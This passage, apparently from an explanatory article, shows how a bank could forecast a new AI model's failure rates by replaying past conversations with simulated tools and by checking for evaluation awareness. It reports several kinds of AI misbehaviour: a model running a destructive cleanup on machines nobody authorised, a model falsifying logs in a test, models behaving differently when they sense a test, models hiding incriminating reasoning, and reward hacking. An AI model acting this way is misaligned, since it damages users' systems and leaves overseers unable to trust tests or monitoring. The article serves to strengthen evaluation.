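The bank should also replay a second sample from a few months earlier. If the new model fails 20 times per 100,000 replies on one sample and 31 times on the other, the bank should publish that range, because a forecast of "about 25" would hide how much the failure rate depends on when the sample was taken.

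The testing system itself can also drift. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns that its estimates are imperfect because its users' traffic and its internal processing change over time. The bank should keep a few hundred saved replies and grade them again before every forecast. If the grader flags a different share of the same replies, something in the bank's system has changed.

### Simulated tools for agents

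Replay is hardest for agents, because their replies depend on things outside the conversation. Suppose the bank's assistant can look up charges, file disputes and move money. During a replay, the new model might look up a charge that the old model didn't look up, so the log contains no result to return. If the bank connects the new model to the live system, the model could file a second dispute or move a customer's money. If the bank disconnects the tools, the model will get only errors. Public chats don't solve this problem, since few WildChat conversations involve tools.

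OpenAI's solution is a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the response each tool would have given. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 repeated the last part of each task while the simulator, which ran on GPT-5.4, supplied the tool responses. The simulator had four aids:

- **The original conversation.** If GPT-5.5 makes the same tool call as GPT-5.4 did, it can get the same result, including any error or outage.
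- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on this copy in an isolated environment and return the actual output.
- **A database of earlier tool calls and responses.** Examples from other conversations show what a particular tool normally returns.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change them.

In a test of realism, a judge model saw the shared beginning of a task and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

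This is a large improvement, but the researchers had adjusted both the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the result may be specific to that simulator and judge. In July, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated run won 42% of the time.

Even at a rate of 49.5%, a simulator can differ from real use in an important way. If outages occur in 1% of real runs and the simulator is perfect except that it never produces one, a judge that recognized every outage and otherwise guessed would pick the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so the missing 1% could contain many of the faults the test is meant to find.

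An incident in the GPT-5.6 card shows how a simulator could hide a fault. An employee authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on them. A simulator with no record of which machines existed might have reported that the three authorized machines were there, and the model would then have done nothing wrong.

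Comparing fault rates is therefore a better test than asking a judge. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with the simulator, it misbehaved about as often as in real use, with the difference roughly within the margin of error. The replay predicted more severe misbehavior for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

The bank could give its own simulator the original conversation, a copy of the customer's account from that day, past responses from the dispute system and read-only access to its policies. It shouldn't let the simulator look up current balances, which may have changed since the customer wrote. The original conversation becomes less useful once the new model acts differently from the old one, which is often when a new fault appears, so people should read a sample of those runs.

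### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with a customer. OpenAI's researchers used three methods to look for this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2.

The first was detection, for which a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished exchange and classified it as real use or a test. The second was stated awareness, for which a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

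The third was metagaming, a broader category that OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

| Source of conversations | Labeled as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
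|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

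Conventional tests were easy to recognize by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replay was far closer to real use on detection and metagaming than any conventional test was. But it was slightly lower than real use on all three measures, and with more than 200,000 conversations in each group, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. For stated awareness, the percentages correspond to about 21 conversations in the replay and 54 in real use. This suggests the replay was not a perfect copy, but because both shares are tiny, the difference probably has little effect on most failure rates.

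The comparison also differed from a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was answering its own traffic, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In a real forecast, a new model would be reading its predecessor's replies, and Wang and colleagues found that some models can recognize such replies.

### Whether awareness changes behavior

Telling a model that it is being tested can considerably change how often it refuses requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added short notes to the same prompts for four models in six languages. When the note announced a formal safety evaluation, the models refused 13.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 3.9 points more of the harmless ones than when it mentioned deployment. An assistant that believed it was being tested might therefore look safer and slightly less helpful than it would be with customers. But a replayed conversation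 normally contains much weaker hints than an announcement.

The effect seems smaller when the model raises the idea of being tested unprompted. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares how a model continues when a sentence about being tested stays in its reasoning and when the researchers cut it. In one comparison, keeping a remark about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 points, while keeping a remark about an ability test made no significant difference. The paper warns against treating these as causal effects, because the two groups of continuations may have differed in other ways.

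Recognizing a test can also make a model less cautious. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, some models comply more readily with harmful requests if the situation seems to have no real consequences. A replay that looks artificial could therefore overstate the bank's failure rate.

The problem may also grow between releases. The share of alignment tests in which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a part of its training that contained no alignment tests. OpenAI reports that such remarks affected how often o3 misbehaved. More recently, according to Transformer, the evaluation organization Apollo Research found so much awareness of being tested in GPT-6 Astra that it did not consider the model's low rate of misbehavior substantial evidence either way.

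### Similar detection rates, different behavior

The 5.4% and 5.1% figures don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves the same way in a replay as in real use.

A replay can change the assistant's behavior even when it doesn't look like a test. If the dispute tool returns an error in every replayed conversation, the new assistant will apologize and suggest calling the bank, so it will have no opportunity to falsely claim that it filed a dispute. A detector that checks only whether an exchange looks like a test would miss this problem, because the conversation looks like an ordinary one about a broken tool. The forecast for calculator hacking probably went wrong in much the same way.

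The model that gave the reply may also recognize a test that the detector misses. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognizing a test, stating that one has recognized it and acting on it. A detector measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and a monitor that reads the reasoning measures what the model states, but neither directly measures what the model does as a result.

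A model can act on its awareness of being tested without stating it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models that researchers had trained to use type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about being tested. Type hints were still more common in tests, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the results show that unstated awareness can affect behavior, but not how often it does.

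There is some evidence that ordinary models can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for this recognition in the internal activity of six open-weight models. A simple measurement of that activity, built from 16 pairs of prompts, distinguished WildChat messages from test questions better than chance in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the measurement barely predicted which replies would contain one. The measurement may partly reflect the difference in style between casual chat and test questions, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention it.

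Stated awareness is also becoming harder to interpret. In a test that gave o3 an opportunity to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at a late stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing its thoughts down. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI now reports separately on oversight gaming, in which a model acts on its thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the test.

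The bank should therefore compare behavior directly. Common behaviors are the most useful to compare because they don't require a large sample. If the current model looks up the customer's account in 40% of 1,000 real replies but only 30% of 1,000 replayed ones, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. The bank would need far more messages to notice a similar change in a fault that occurs 24 times in 100,000.

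### Checks and signs of failure

The bank can make all but the last of these checks before it switches models.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Read 50 conversations exactly as the new model receives them | The system prompt, customer record or an attachment is missing, the date is wrong, or part of the old reply remains |
| Have the current model answer its own recent traffic | Its failure rates differ from the real ones by more than chance allows |
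| Compare refusals, length and use of each tool in those replies with real replies | A common behavior is clearly more or less frequent in the replay |
| Replay first messages and later messages separately | The current model matches its real failure rate on first messages but not on later ones |
| Replay a recent period and an earlier one | The two forecasts differ by more than the old and new models do |
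| Grade a fixed set of saved replies again | The grader flags a different share than last time |
| Ask a judge model to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one | It is right much more than half the time, or keeps giving the same detail as its reason |
| Count errors and outages in the simulated tool responses | They are rarer than in the real logs |
| Run a test detector on real and replayed conversations | It labels more of the replayed ones as tests, or mentions their formatting |
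| Replay some messages twice, once with a note that this is a test | The replies change, so the bank can't assume that awareness is harmless |
| After the switch, compare the forecast with the real rates | Several rates fall outside the published ranges, or most of the errors are in the same direction |
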